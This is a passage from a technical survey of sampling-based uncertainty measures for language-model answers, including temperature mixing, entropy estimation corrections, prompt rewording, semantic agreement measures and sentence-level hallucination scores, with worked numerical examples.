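1. Choose a range of temperatures, such as 0.1 to 1.0.
2. Draw r temperatures from that range.
3. Ask the question once at each of them.
4. Compute any measure based on repeated answers as usual.

In their experiments r was 5, and they drew without replacement from five evenly spaced temperatures, so every question got one answer at each of 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0. Despite the name, the set of temperatures was not random.

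Cecere and colleagues tested four models on four datasets. They compared the results with an "oracle", the fixed temperature that turned out best on the test questions themselves, which nobody could know in advance. On average, AUROC fell short of the oracle's by

- 3.77% with mixed temperatures,
- 5.34% with the fixed temperature that had worked best on other models and datasets,
- 5.85% with a fixed temperature picked at random.

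They describe mixed temperatures as statistically comparable to the oracle, but failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none. With Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, for example, discrete semantic entropy scored 0.75 with mixed temperatures and 0.81 with the oracle.

For discrete semantic entropy, the version that needs only text, their figures give average gaps of 2.3%, 4.5% and 6.0%. Most of the advantage over the best fixed temperature comes from one model, Falcon-40B. Without it, the first two gaps are 2.7% and 3.1%. Mixing temperatures seems mainly to protect against a bad choice of temperature, which is still useful for someone with no labeled questions.

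*SIMBA UQ* (2025) also draws answers at several temperatures. *When can you TRUST Large Language Models?* (2026) introduces the TRUST score (Temperature-Related Unambiguity via Similarity Tracking), which measures how similar in meaning several outputs of a model are, so it applies to any system that takes in text and returns text. According to the abstract, the score strongly outperforms standard methods at detecting hallucinations and estimating difficulty.

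### The number of answers

Entropy computed from counts is too low on average. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time, so the true entropy is 0.69, and someone draws five answers.

| Split | Probability | Entropy from counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 2/32 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 10/32 | 0.50 |
| 3 to 2 | 20/32 | 0.67 |

The average is 0.58, and no split reaches 0.69. With ten answers, the average rises to 0.64. The observed shares are right on average, but because entropy is concave, the average of their entropies is lower than the entropy of their average.

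Meanings missing from the sample increase the shortfall. Five answers can have at most five meanings, so their entropy cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61. For ten answers the limit is 2.30. A question with twenty equally likely meanings has an entropy of 3.00, which is above both limits.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the error on five models with up to 12 billion parameters by comparing the entropy from the counts of ten answers with a reference computed from a hundred answers and their token probabilities. The mean squared error was between 1.64 and 2.04 on BioASQ (biomedical questions), or a typical error of about 1.3 to 1.4, and between 0.09 and 0.68 on HotpotQA (general-knowledge questions). A hundred answers can also miss meanings, so the true errors may be larger.

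Most corrections start from the number of meanings that came up exactly once, f₁. If there are many of these, there are probably others that did not come up at all. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage is

$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{r}.$$

Coverage, as *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) defines it, is the total probability of everything that has appeared in the sample at least once. The Chao–Shen estimator, which ecologists use to allow for species they have not yet seen, puts this estimate into the entropy formula:

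$$\hat H = -\sum_k \frac{\hat C \hat p_k \log(\hat C \hat p_k)}{1 - (1 - \hat C \hat p_k)^r},$$

where p̂ₖ is the observed share of meaning k. Multiplying by Ĉ shrinks the observed shares to leave room for unseen meanings. The denominator is the probability that a meaning of that size appears at all in r draws. Dividing by it gives rare meanings extra weight, on behalf of similar ones that the sample missed.

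In the example with five answers, the correction works as follows:

- For a 4-to-1 split, one meaning came up once, so Ĉ = 0.8. The shares shrink from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.64 and 0.16, and the estimate is 0.79.
- For a 3-to-2 split, no meaning came up only once, so Ĉ = 1, and the estimate is 0.71.
- For a 5-to-0 split, the estimate is still 0.

The average is now 0.69, which is correct, but a 4-to-1 split now counts as more uncertain than a 3-to-2 split. A correction can therefore improve the estimate of entropy and still make the ranking of questions worse.

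The same idea gives an estimate of the number of distinct meanings. If k meanings came up, McCabe and colleagues estimate the total as

$$\frac{k}{\hat C} = \frac{kr}{r - f_1},$$

which is 2.5 for the 4-to-1 split. This treats the share of probability covered as if it were the share of meanings seen. The two are equal if all meanings are equally likely. Unseen meanings are usually rarer than the others, however, so there are more of them than the formula suggests. The formula also breaks down when every answer is different, because r − f₁ is then 0.

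To avoid that failure, McCabe and colleagues combine this estimate with a continuous count of meanings that Lin and colleagues compute from the similarities between answers. The hybrid uses the larger of the two numbers, or only the continuous count if all the answers differ. Correcting the entropy with this hybrid reduced the mean squared error on BioASQ to between 0.69 and 0.83. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) also combines the two kinds of evidence and finds that the gains occur mostly with the smallest samples.

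McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, estimate the missing probability m in a different way. A meaning with probability p stays unseen in r draws with probability (1 − p)ʳ. If the unseen meanings have total probability m, and there are ν of them with equal shares, then the amount that should be missing is the right-hand side of

$$m = (1-m)\sum_k \hat p_k \big(1-(1-m)\hat p_k\big)^r + m\left(1-\frac{m}{\nu}\right)^r.$$

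SENECA estimates ν separately and solves the equation for m. In simulations with ten draws from uniform distributions over more than ten categories, its typical error was 0.49, compared with 0.73 for Chao–Shen and 1.39 for plain counts.

These gains mostly disappear when the task is to detect wrong answers. McCabe and Huang tested five language models on six datasets. SENECA and four other corrected estimators all had a higher pooled AUROC than uncorrected semantic entropy, but they differed from one another by at most 0.00055. The continuous count of meanings did better than any of them, even though it does not estimate entropy. When ranking questions, drawing the same number of answers for each probably matters more than choosing a particular correction.

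### Rewording the prompt

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) classifies measures by whether they vary the sampled answer, the wording of the input or the model. Repeating a prompt varies only the answer. Suppose a model always replies "Canberra" to "What is the capital of Australia?" and always "Sydney" to "Which city is Australia's capital?". Repeating either prompt gives an entropy of 0, however many answers the user draws, while drawing half the answers from each prompt gives 0.69. If W is the wording in the decomposition by Walha and colleagues, all of this uncertainty is in the term B.

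*Inv-Entropy* gives a reason to expect that rewording reveals errors. If two prompts mean the same, they have the same right answer, so a model that answers them differently is wrong at least once. The formal version concerns a smooth function f* (the truth) and an approximation f̂ (the model). It moves the input x by small random steps of size σ in directions that leave f* unchanged. The variance of the model's output is then

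$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\operatorname{Var}\big[\hat f(x')\big] \approx \lVert\nabla \hat f(x)\rVert^2 \sin^2\theta,$$

where θ is the angle between the gradients of f̂ and f*. If both functions respond to the same changes in the input, θ is 0 and the variance disappears. But it also disappears if the model is always wrong by the same amount. Since prompts are not points in a smooth space, the result is better seen as an analogy than as a guarantee for language models.

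SPUQ (Sampling with Perturbation for Uncertainty Quantification) turns the idea into a confidence score. As Wang and Zhang describe it, the method has three steps:

1. Make variants x₁, …, xₙ of the original prompt x₀ by rewording it, inserting dummy tokens or rewriting the system message. The temperature can change too.
2. Get an answer y₀ to the original and one answer yᵢ to each variant.
3. Average the similarity of each yᵢ to y₀, giving more weight to variants that are closer to the original prompt:

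$$C(x_0, y_0) = \frac{\sum_i s(y_0, y_i)\, s(x_0, x_i)}{\sum_i s(x_0, x_i)}.$$

Suppose three variants have similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 to the original. The first two produce the original answer and the third produces an unrelated one. The confidence is 1.8/2.4 = 0.75, higher than the unweighted 0.67 because the least similar variant counts least. A second version of SPUQ averages the model's stated confidence over the original and the variants.

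Inverse-Entropy, the measure that *Inv-Entropy* proposes, compares the pattern of similarities among prompts with the pattern among answers:

1. Have another model write nine paraphrases, which makes ten prompts with the original.
2. Ask each prompt r times, and pick one of its answers at random.
3. Put the similarities between prompts in a matrix and divide each row by its sum, to get P_x. Do the same with the picked answers to get P_y.
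4. Multiply the matrices and take the diagonal entries qᵢ of P_yP_x. Each is the probability of returning to prompt i after a step to a similar answer and then a step to a similar prompt.
5. Compute −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ.
6. Pick new answers, repeat the calculation, and average the results.

An example shows how much this score depends on the paraphrases. Suppose there are ten prompts, each with a similarity of 0.8 to every other. If all the answers are the same, every qᵢ is 0.10 and the score is 2.30. If all the answers are unrelated, every qᵢ is 0.12 and the score is 2.57. (The qᵢ then add up to 1.22, so the score is not the entropy of a single probability distribution.) But if the auxiliary model rates the ten prompts as identical in meaning, with similarities of 1, the score is 2.30 whatever the answers are.

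The paraphrases therefore have to differ noticeably for the score to register disagreement. This may help explain why AUROC improved when the researchers replaced them with more varied prompts, made by substituting or deleting keywords and recombining pieces of sentences. Such edits can also change a question's meaning, and then a different answer may be correct.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo, Inverse-Entropy had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.78 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, compared with 0.58 and 0.52 for semantic entropy. With only one answer per prompt, Inverse-Entropy fell to 0.74 and 0.60, so sampling several answers to each reworded prompt still helps. The comparison with other methods may be unreliable. Kernel Language Entropy scored between 0.33 and 0.36 on all five datasets, well below chance, while McCabe and colleagues found it among the best. A reversed sign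 or another implementation error could explain the low scores.

### Randomness at temperature zero

Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where repeated answers should be identical. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM Settings* (2024) found that none of the models it tested had repeatable accuracy on every task under settings meant to remove randomness. It proposes two agreement rates: the share of questions on which N runs return exactly the same text, and the share on which they return the same final answer.

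Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, trace the variation to the way servers do arithmetic, drawing on work by the company Thinking Machines Lab:

1. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order matters. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.
2. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions.
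3. Token probabilities therefore shift slightly with other people's traffic. If two tokens are almost tied, a different one may come out ahead.
4. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer can change too.

They define a hosted model's background temperature as the temperature at which an ideal system, free of this noise, would vary as much as the hosted model does at a nominal temperature of zero. No such system is available, so they use small models on their own hardware as references.

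They asked gpt-4.1-nano 200 questions, 100 times each, at temperature zero, with answers of up to 32 tokens, and recorded the largest share of identical answers for each question. They then asked a reference model the same questions 32 times at each of many temperatures, and looked for the temperature where the distribution of these shares was closest to gpt-4.1-nano's. The best-matching temperature was 0.05 with SmolLM3-3B as the reference and 0.10 with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so they report the average, 0.075. Using 30 questions per model, they got averages of 0.065 for gemini-2.0-flash, 0.015 for grok-3-mini and 0 for claude-sonnet-4.

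These pilot estimates are rough, since changing the reference model doubled one of them. The unequal number of runs also matters, because the largest share of identical answers tends to be higher in 32 runs than in 100. Even so, the results suggest that repeated answers at temperature zero are a poor basis for an uncertainty score. Claude-sonnet-4 gave the same answer every time, so its score would be 0 for every question, whether or not the answer was right. The score for gpt-4.1-nano would partly depend on how busy the server was.

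### Settings that users can still control

Much of the research on temperature assumes that users can set it freely, but the newest hosted models restrict it. OpenAI's GPT-6 models accept a temperature only with reasoning turned off. Anthropic tells developers to omit the temperature for Claude Fable 5.2, along with top_p and top_k, which limit the choice to the most likely tokens. Reasoning is always on in that model, and users can choose only among five levels of effort. For the previous version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* specifies that the temperature must be 1.0 or unset.

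| Model | Temperature | Default reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | not adjustable | reasoning cannot be turned off |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | adjustable only at effort "none" | medium |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | to be omitted | high |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0 or unset | high |

The default effort for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna comes from EvoLink, which resells access to them. Defaults differ, so a user who leaves the effort unset may be comparing one model at medium effort with another at high effort.

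An interface can also accept a setting without applying it. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature in the request. Someone who sets the temperature to 0.3 will therefore report a value that the model never used, and requesting five answers at five different temperatures would produce all five at the same temperature.

A seed, the number that starts a random number generator, would in principle let users repeat random draws. A third-party reference, *openai chat completions*, lists it among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 reject. These models also reject requests for several answers at once, so the user has to send the prompt r times.

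For models with these limits, the scorer can still choose the number of answers, the wording of the question, the system prompt and usually the reasoning effort. SPUQ and Inverse-Entropy remain usable because neither requires changing the temperature, but Monte Carlo Temperature can't be used because it does.

Users also have partial control over the model version. OpenAI's *Changelog* notes that requests for gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol, so recording only the shorter name does not identify the model. Dated versions are more precise, but they expire. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 on April 1, 2027, after which customers cannot draw new answers from it to check an old score.

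## Measuring agreement among sampled answers

The scorer has to identify which sampled answers agree and combine those judgments into one number. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, all five answers are worded differently, but three mean Canberra and two mean Sydney.

### Comparing two answers

The simplest test is whether two strings are identical. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, define the exact match rate of an answer y as the share of the m other answers that equal it:

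$$\text{EMR}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[y = y_j].$$

The rate for "Canberra." is 0 out of 4. The test penalizes small differences in phrasing and suits only tasks with a single correct answer.

Word overlap is more lenient. The Jaccard similarity of two answers is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" share five of seven words, for a similarity of 0.71. "Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" share one of six, for 0.17, so the contradictory pair scores much higher than the equivalent one. Overlap is less misleading for longer text. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* that average word overlap was the second-best text-only measure for summaries and translations, although it did poorly on question answering.

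*Semantic Uncertainty* uses an entailment model to compare meanings, and counts two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. The entailment model's input has to include the question with each answer, because an answer like "Canberra" is not a statement by itself and entails nothing. The researchers labeled 300 of a language model's answers by hand, and the entailment model was correct about 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. But five answers to a question make ten pairs, so if each verdict had an independent 7% chance of being wrong, about half of all questions would have at least one wrong verdict.

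Requiring entailment in both directions can be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Two of the model's answers gave the date 1 October 1998 and one gave only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the year-only answer in a separate group. If those three answers were the whole sample, the semantic entropy would be 0.64, although none of them conflict.

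For biographies, the same researchers use a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule puts all three BSkyB answers together, but Lin and colleagues point out that an entailment model's predictions are not guaranteed to be transitive. For example, "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 October 1998", but the two full dates contradict each other.

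The order of the answers then matters. The usual algorithm takes the answers one at a time and compares each with only the first member of every existing group:

- If "1998" comes first, both dates match it. There is one group, and the entropy is 0.
- If "1 October 1998" comes first, "1998" joins it but "3 October 1998" starts a new group. The entropy is 0.64.

The algorithm is faster because it compares fewer pairs, five instead of ten for the five answers about Australia. Measures that use all the pairs, such as the graph measures below, do not depend on the order.

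Embedding similarity gives a degree of agreement instead of a yes or no. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector e(y), and the similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$s_{\cos}(y_i, y_j) = \frac{e(y_i) \cdot e(y_j)}{\lVert e(y_i)\rVert\,\lVert e(y_j)\rVert}.$$

The method takes little compute because the embedding model runs once per answer rather than once per pair. But texts about the same subject can have similar vectors even when they disagree, and Wang and Zhang warn that semantically similar responses may still differ in crucial details. For example, "It launched on 1 October 1998" and "It launched on 1 October 1999" differ in only one digit. If an embedding model gave every Canberra–Sydney pair a similarity of 0.9, the average dissimilarity of the ten pairs would be 0.06, compared with 0.60 for a perfect comparison.

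A general language model can also act as the judge. Farquhar and colleagues showed it the question and two answers and asked whether the first entailed the second. They used GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its verdicts agreed well with those of human raters. For biographies, DeBERTa with the looser rule worked better, although DeBERTa is a much smaller classifier. The judge still needs to be capable enough. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) asked models whether a passage supported a sentence, and the largest GPT-3 model could do this, but a smaller GPT-3 model and LLaMA could not.

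### Counting meanings

Suppose the comparison works perfectly, with a similarity of 1 for pairs of answers that mean the same and 0 for all other pairs. The measures then differ only in their arithmetic. Let n be the number of answers and pₖ the share with meaning k, here 0.6 for Canberra and 0.4 for Sydney.

String entropy, which ignores meaning, is again 1.61. Semantic entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, is 0.67.

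The original estimator in *Semantic Uncertainty* averaged −log pₖ over the groups, giving each group the same weight. It gives 0.71 for the 3-to-2 split in the example and 0.92 for a 4-to-1 split, so it rates the more lopsided sample as more uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues weight each group by its probability, which gives 0.67 for the 3-to-2 split and 0.50 for the 4-to-1 split.

That first version also used token probabilities, but the paper tested a simpler score, the number of distinct meanings among the answers, which needs only their text. Meta's 30-billion-parameter OPT model gave ten answers to each question. On TriviaQA, the answers had an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The count had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. The difference was larger on CoQA, where the count had an AUROC of 0.66 and semantic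 entropy had 0.77.

Lin and colleagues then built measures that use only text and allow for degrees of similarity. They treat the answers as the nodes of a graph and give each pair a weight wᵢⱼ, the average of its similarities in the two directions. The degree of an answer is its total similarity to all the answers, including itself:

$$D_{ii} = \sum_{j} w_{ij}, \qquad U_{\text{Deg}}(x) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i (n - D_{ii}), \qquad C_{\text{Deg}}(x, y_i) = \frac{D_{ii}}{n}.$$

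In the example, each Canberra answer has degree 3 and each Sydney answer has degree 2. The degrees add up to 13, so the uncertainty is (25 − 13)/25 = 0.48. Each answer's confidence equals the share of answers that agree with it, which is 0.6 for Canberra and 0.4 for Sydney.

A closely related score is one minus the average similarity of the pairs. Wang and Zhang give it as

$$U(x) = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} s(y_i, y_j).$$

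Four of the ten pairs agree, so the pairwise score is 0.60. The degree measure is lower, at 0.48 (0.60 × 4/5), only because it includes each answer's perfect similarity to itself. The choice of measure affects comparisons between samples of different sizes. If all the answers disagree, the pairwise score is always 1, but the degree measure is 0.80 with five answers and 0.95 with twenty.

The next measure counts meanings without forming groups. It uses the normalized Laplacian of the graph,

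$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}, \qquad U_{\text{EigV}}(x) = \sum_k \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_k),$$

where W is the matrix of weights, D is the diagonal matrix of degrees and λₖ are the eigenvalues of L. A standard theorem states that L has one eigenvalue of 0 for each separate cluster in the graph. Here the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the sum is 2, the number of meanings.

With graded similarities, the sum need not be a whole number. If every Canberra answer had a similarity of 0.1 to every Sydney answer, the sum would be 1.81. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the sum was slightly more than 2 for ten answers about which band Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters played in, and almost 6 for ten answers about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier.

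Another measure, eccentricity, uses the eigenvectors as coordinates for each answer and assigns low confidence to answers far from the average position. In the example, using the eigenvectors of the two zero eigenvalues, each Canberra answer is 0.37 from the average position and each Sydney answer is 0.55 from it. Lin and colleagues take the square root of the sum of the squared distances, which gives 1.00. Wang and Zhang define the same measure as the average distance, which gives 0.44, so a reported eccentricity is ambiguous unless the formula is also stated.

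### Kernel and nearest-neighbor measures

Kernel Language Entropy is the entropy of the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix. In the version that did best in their comparisons, Nikitin and colleagues build this matrix with a heat kernel. It uses the unnormalized Laplacian L = D − W and a setting t:

$$K_t = e^{-tL}, \qquad \tilde K(i,j) = \frac{K_t(i,j)}{n\sqrt{K_t(i,i)\,K_t(j,j)}}.$$

The name comes from physics. If heat starts at one answer and flows along the links of the graph, Kₜ gives its distribution after time t. At t = 1, the computation for the example runs as follows:

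1. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 3 and 3 for the Canberra group and 0 and 2 for the Sydney group.
2. The heat kernel turns each eigenvalue λ into exp(−λ), which gives 1, 0.050 and 0.050 for Canberra and 1 and 0.135 for Sydney.
3. The normalization rescales each group to its share of the answers. Canberra's values become 0.546, 0.027 and 0.027, and Sydney's become 0.352 and 0.048.
4. The entropy of these five numbers is 1.04.

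The result depends heavily on t. At t = 0 no heat has moved, so every answer counts as distinct and the entropy is 1.61, the same as the entropy over strings. It falls to 1.04 at t = 1 and 0.73 at t = 2, and approaches the semantic entropy, 0.67, as t increases further.

The entropy stops falling at 0.67 only because no link connects the Canberra answers to the Sydney answers. If each Canberra answer had a similarity of 0.1 to each Sydney answer, heat would eventually spread over the whole graph. The entropy would be 0.04 at t = 10 and would continue to fall towards 0, as if the model had given only one answer. To avoid such settings, Nikitin and colleagues plot the entropy of artificial graphs as they add links, and rule out values of t at which it falls towards 0 too quickly.

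The effect of setting t = 1 depends on how the weights are scaled. Nikitin and colleagues count entailment as 1 and a neutral verdict as one half, and add the two directions, so two equivalent answers have a weight of 2. Wang and Zhang average the two directions, so the weight is 1. Doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling t, so at t = 1 the example gives 0.73 under the first convention and 1.04 under the second.

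Nguyen and colleagues avoid both groups and eigenvalues. Their measure, Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy, first adds up each answer's similarities to all n answers, including itself, on an exponential scale. The score is minus the average logarithm of these sums:

$$S_i = \sum_{j} e^{s(y_i, y_j)/\tau}, \qquad U_{\text{SNNE}}(x) = -\frac{\log S_1 + \dots + \log S_n}{n},$$

where τ is a scale setting, unrelated to the typicality in earlier sections. Because of the exponential, the most similar answers dominate the sum, which is meant to reduce the influence of outliers.

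With τ = 1, the sum is 3e + 2 = 10.15 for a Canberra answer and 2e + 3 = 8.44 for a Sydney answer. The score is −2.24, compared with −2.61 if all five answers agreed and −1.90 if none did, so it is hard to interpret without other scores from the same settings.

The measure exactly reproduces discrete semantic entropy only if answers with different meanings have a similarity of minus infinity. If their similarity is 0, each one still adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum. This hardly matters when τ is small. At τ = 0.1, an equivalent answer adds about 22,000, so the score is nearly semantic entropy shifted by a constant.

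For a particular choice of similarity, the nearest-neighbor score also differs only by a constant from the older similarity-sensitive entropy that Miller studies. If two answers have similarity K = exp((s − 1)/τ), and identical answers have s = 1, then the entropy equals the score plus log n + 1/τ. In the example, the entropy is −2.24 + 1.61 + 1 = 0.37.

### One quantity on several scales

Counting only group sizes, five answers can split into groups in seven ways. The table gives each measure for every split, again with similarities of 1 and 0. The capital example is the 3–2 row.

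| Split | Eigenvalue sum | Semantic entropy | Degree measure | One minus mean similarity | Kernel entropy, t = 1 | Nearest-neighbor entropy, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | −2.61 |
| 4–1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.71 | −2.36 |
| 3–2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 1.04 | −2.24 |
| 3–1–1 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 1.17 | −2.15 |
| 2–2–1 | 3 | 1.05 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.35 | −2.09 |
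| 2–1–1–1 | 4 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 1.48 | −2.00 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 5 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.61 | −1.90 |

Every column except the eigenvalue sum ranks the seven splits in the same order. AUROC depends only on order, so these five measures must have the same AUROC on samples of five answers with yes-or-no comparisons. The eigenvalue sum loses some information because it gives 4–1 the same value as 3–2, and 3–1–1 the same value as 2–2–1.

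The simpler measures are all functions of the shares pₖ. The degree measure is 1 − Σpₖ², the probability that two answers drawn with replacement from the sample disagree. Ecologists convert such measures into an effective number of species, and the same conversion gives an effective number of meanings. In the example, this number is 2 from the eigenvalue sum, exp(0.67) = 1.96 from semantic entropy and 1/(1 − 0.48) = 1.92 from the degree measure.

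With more answers, semantic entropy and the degree measure can produce slightly different orders. If ten answers split 7–2–1, the semantic entropy is 0.80 and the degree measure is 0.46. For a 6–4 split, they are 0.67 and 0.48. Entropy gives more weight to the rare third meaning, and the degree measure to the size of the majority. Larger differences in published results must come from the similarities, from settings such as t, or from how each method forms its groups.

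### Does graded similarity help?

Much of the work since 2024 has tried to use graded similarities between answers. Nguyen and colleagues argue that these might matter more for newer models, whose answers tend to be longer. On five question-answering datasets, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini averaged 4.1 and 4.9 words per answer, compared with 2.3 for Llama2-7B. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, average answer length had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the number of groups. When each of n answers forms its own group, discrete semantic entropy is log n for every question, so it cannot rank the questions by uncertainty. Even then, a graded measure can separate five near-paraphrases from five unrelated claims.

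In their tests, nearest-neighbor entropy did better than semantic entropy on question answering, summarization and translation. They also found that the heat-kernel version of Kernel Language Entropy did worse than discrete semantic entropy on question answering. This conflicts with the results of Nikitin and colleagues, who measured, for example, an AUROC of 0.84 for the heat kernel and 0.77 for discrete semantic entropy with Llama 2 70B Chat on TriviaQA. The conflict could be due to the different language models the two groups used, or to a different setting of t, since the score depends strongly on it.

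Some measures of spread give odd results even in simple cases. Wang and Zhang describe SINdex (Semantic INconsistency Index), a 2025 measure that multiplies each group's share by the average similarity between pairs of answers in the group before taking the entropy. This is meant to make a loosely connected group add uncertainty, but −p log p rises with p only up to about 0.37 and then falls. If the two Sydney answers had a similarity of only 0.5, their adjusted share would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and their contribution from 0.37 to 0.32, so the looser group would lower the score. The formula is also undefined for a group with one answer, which contains no pairs, so an implementation needs an extra rule for that case.

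Another method, Convex Hull, places the answers' embeddings on a plane, groups nearby points and adds up the areas that the groups cover. If all the Canberra answers fall on one point and all the Sydney answers on another, both areas are 0, so the score is the same as for perfect agreement.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Volume*, measure the volume that the embeddings span. They scale the vectors to length 1, reduce their dimension, put them in the columns of a matrix V and compute

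$$\log\det\!\left(V^{\top}V + \varepsilon I\right), \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-10}.$$

The small ε keeps the logarithm finite when two embeddings are identical. The paper reports better results than semantic entropy at detecting both wrong answers and ambiguous questions. It describes semantic entropy as a special case of its measure.

On the idealized example, the measure is closer to a count of meanings. Suppose that answers with the same meaning have identical vectors, answers with different meanings have perpendicular vectors, and there is no dimension reduction. The score is then −90.5 when all five answers agree, −67.7 for a 4–1 split and −67.3 for a 3–2 split. Each additional meaning adds about 23, while the sizes of the groups hardly matter. The steps would be smaller for paraphrases, because their real embeddings are not identical. Exact repeats of a short answer would produce steps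 of about 23, and the arbitrary choice of ε would then largely determine the scale.

### Doing without a semantic model

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, take the opposite approach for tasks where a program can compare the final answers directly. Their score, answer instability, is the entropy of the answers that a parser extracts, so its definition includes the parser instead of an entailment model. They return the majority answer. The parser extracts the last number from a solution to a math problem, or the letter from a reply to a multiple-choice question, and treats 26 and 26.00 as equal. For the five capital answers, a parser that extracts the city would give "Canberra" three times and "Sydney" twice, and the score would again be 0.67.

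One study drew five answers to each of 130 prompts from four models. The AUROC of agreement ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and for every model it was close to the AUROC of semantic entropy. The study concludes that grouping by meaning adds no measurable benefit for structured answers. However, its version of semantic entropy also grouped the extracted answers by exact match, so the experiment compared two nearly identical measures and cannot show whether an entailment model would have helped.

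The AUROC was 0.66 for multiple-choice questions, 0.68 for math and 0.96 for instructions with a constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. The last result needs care because the parser recorded only whether each answer met the constraint, which was also the criterion for being correct. Anyone who can run that check can tell whether an answer is correct without an uncertainty score.

The results for math and multiple choice are more informative. When the answer is a number or a letter, a few lines of code can replace the entailment model. The code doesn't make the model's mistakes about dates, and its results don't depend on the order of the answers. This doesn't work for open-ended questions, because no simple rule can extract the answer.

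### Long answers

A long answer makes many claims, so two samples can agree on some and disagree on others. They can also cover different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues found that when GPT-4 rewrote a sentence of a biography, it might describe the person's family one time and their profession the next. Semantic entropy over whole passages would treat this variation as uncertainty, so most methods for long text score smaller units.

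SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, scores one sentence at a time. It draws N further passages from the same prompt and measures how far they contradict the sentence rᵢ. In the version with an entailment model,

$$U(r_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e} + e^{z_c}},$$

where z_c and z_e are the classifier's raw scores for contradiction and entailment when it compares the sentence with passage n. The formula leaves out the neutral class.

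Take an invented passage: "Canberra is the capital of Australia. Construction of the city began in 1923." The date is wrong, since construction began in 1913. Five further passages all name Canberra as the capital. Three date the construction to 1913, one to 1923, and one gives no date. For the second sentence, the terms of the sum might be:

- 0.95 for each of the three passages with 1913,
- 0.05 for the passage with 1923,
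- 0.60 for the passage without a date.

The average is 0.70, while the first sentence would score close to 0. The method identifies the doubtful sentence, which a single score for the whole passage could not do.

The last term shows a weakness of the method, which can count a passage as moderately strong evidence against a date it doesn't mention. Suppose the classifier rates the passage without a date 95% neutral, 3% contradictory and 2% entailing. Excluding the neutral class rescales the other two to 0.60 and 0.40. A second version uses a language model to judge whether each passage supports the sentence, and scores yes as 0 and no as 1. The passage without a date would probably score 1, and the sentence would score 4/5 = 0.80. In both versions, a true fact that the sampled model rarely mentions can look like an error.

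Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 passages that GPT-3 had written about people and topics from Wikipedia. Human annotators found inaccuracies in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Agreement scores computed from 20 further passages per prompt detected inaccurate sentences considerably better than GPT-3's token probabilities did.

Wang and Zhang describe LUQ (Long-text Uncertainty Quantification), a similar method that checks how far the other sampled responses entail each sentence of a response. A variant, LUQ-Atomic, first splits the response into single facts, so a correct city and a wrong date in the same sentence can receive separate scores.

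Claim graphs go further and collect the claims from all the responses. In a method from 2024 that Wang and Zhang describe, a model extracts the claims and merges duplicates, and the graph links each claim to every response that supports it. A claim's confidence is its closeness centrality, which is high if short paths lead from it to the rest of the graph. For a connected graph with V nodes,

$$C(f) = \frac{V - 1}{\sum_{u} \text{dist}(f, u)}.$$

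In the Canberra case, the graph has nine nodes, six for the responses and three for the claims.

| Claim | Responses that support it | Sum of distances | Centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital | 6 of 6 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Construction began in 1913 | 3 of 6 | 18 | 0.44 |
| Construction began in 1923 | 2 of 6 | 20 | 0.40 |

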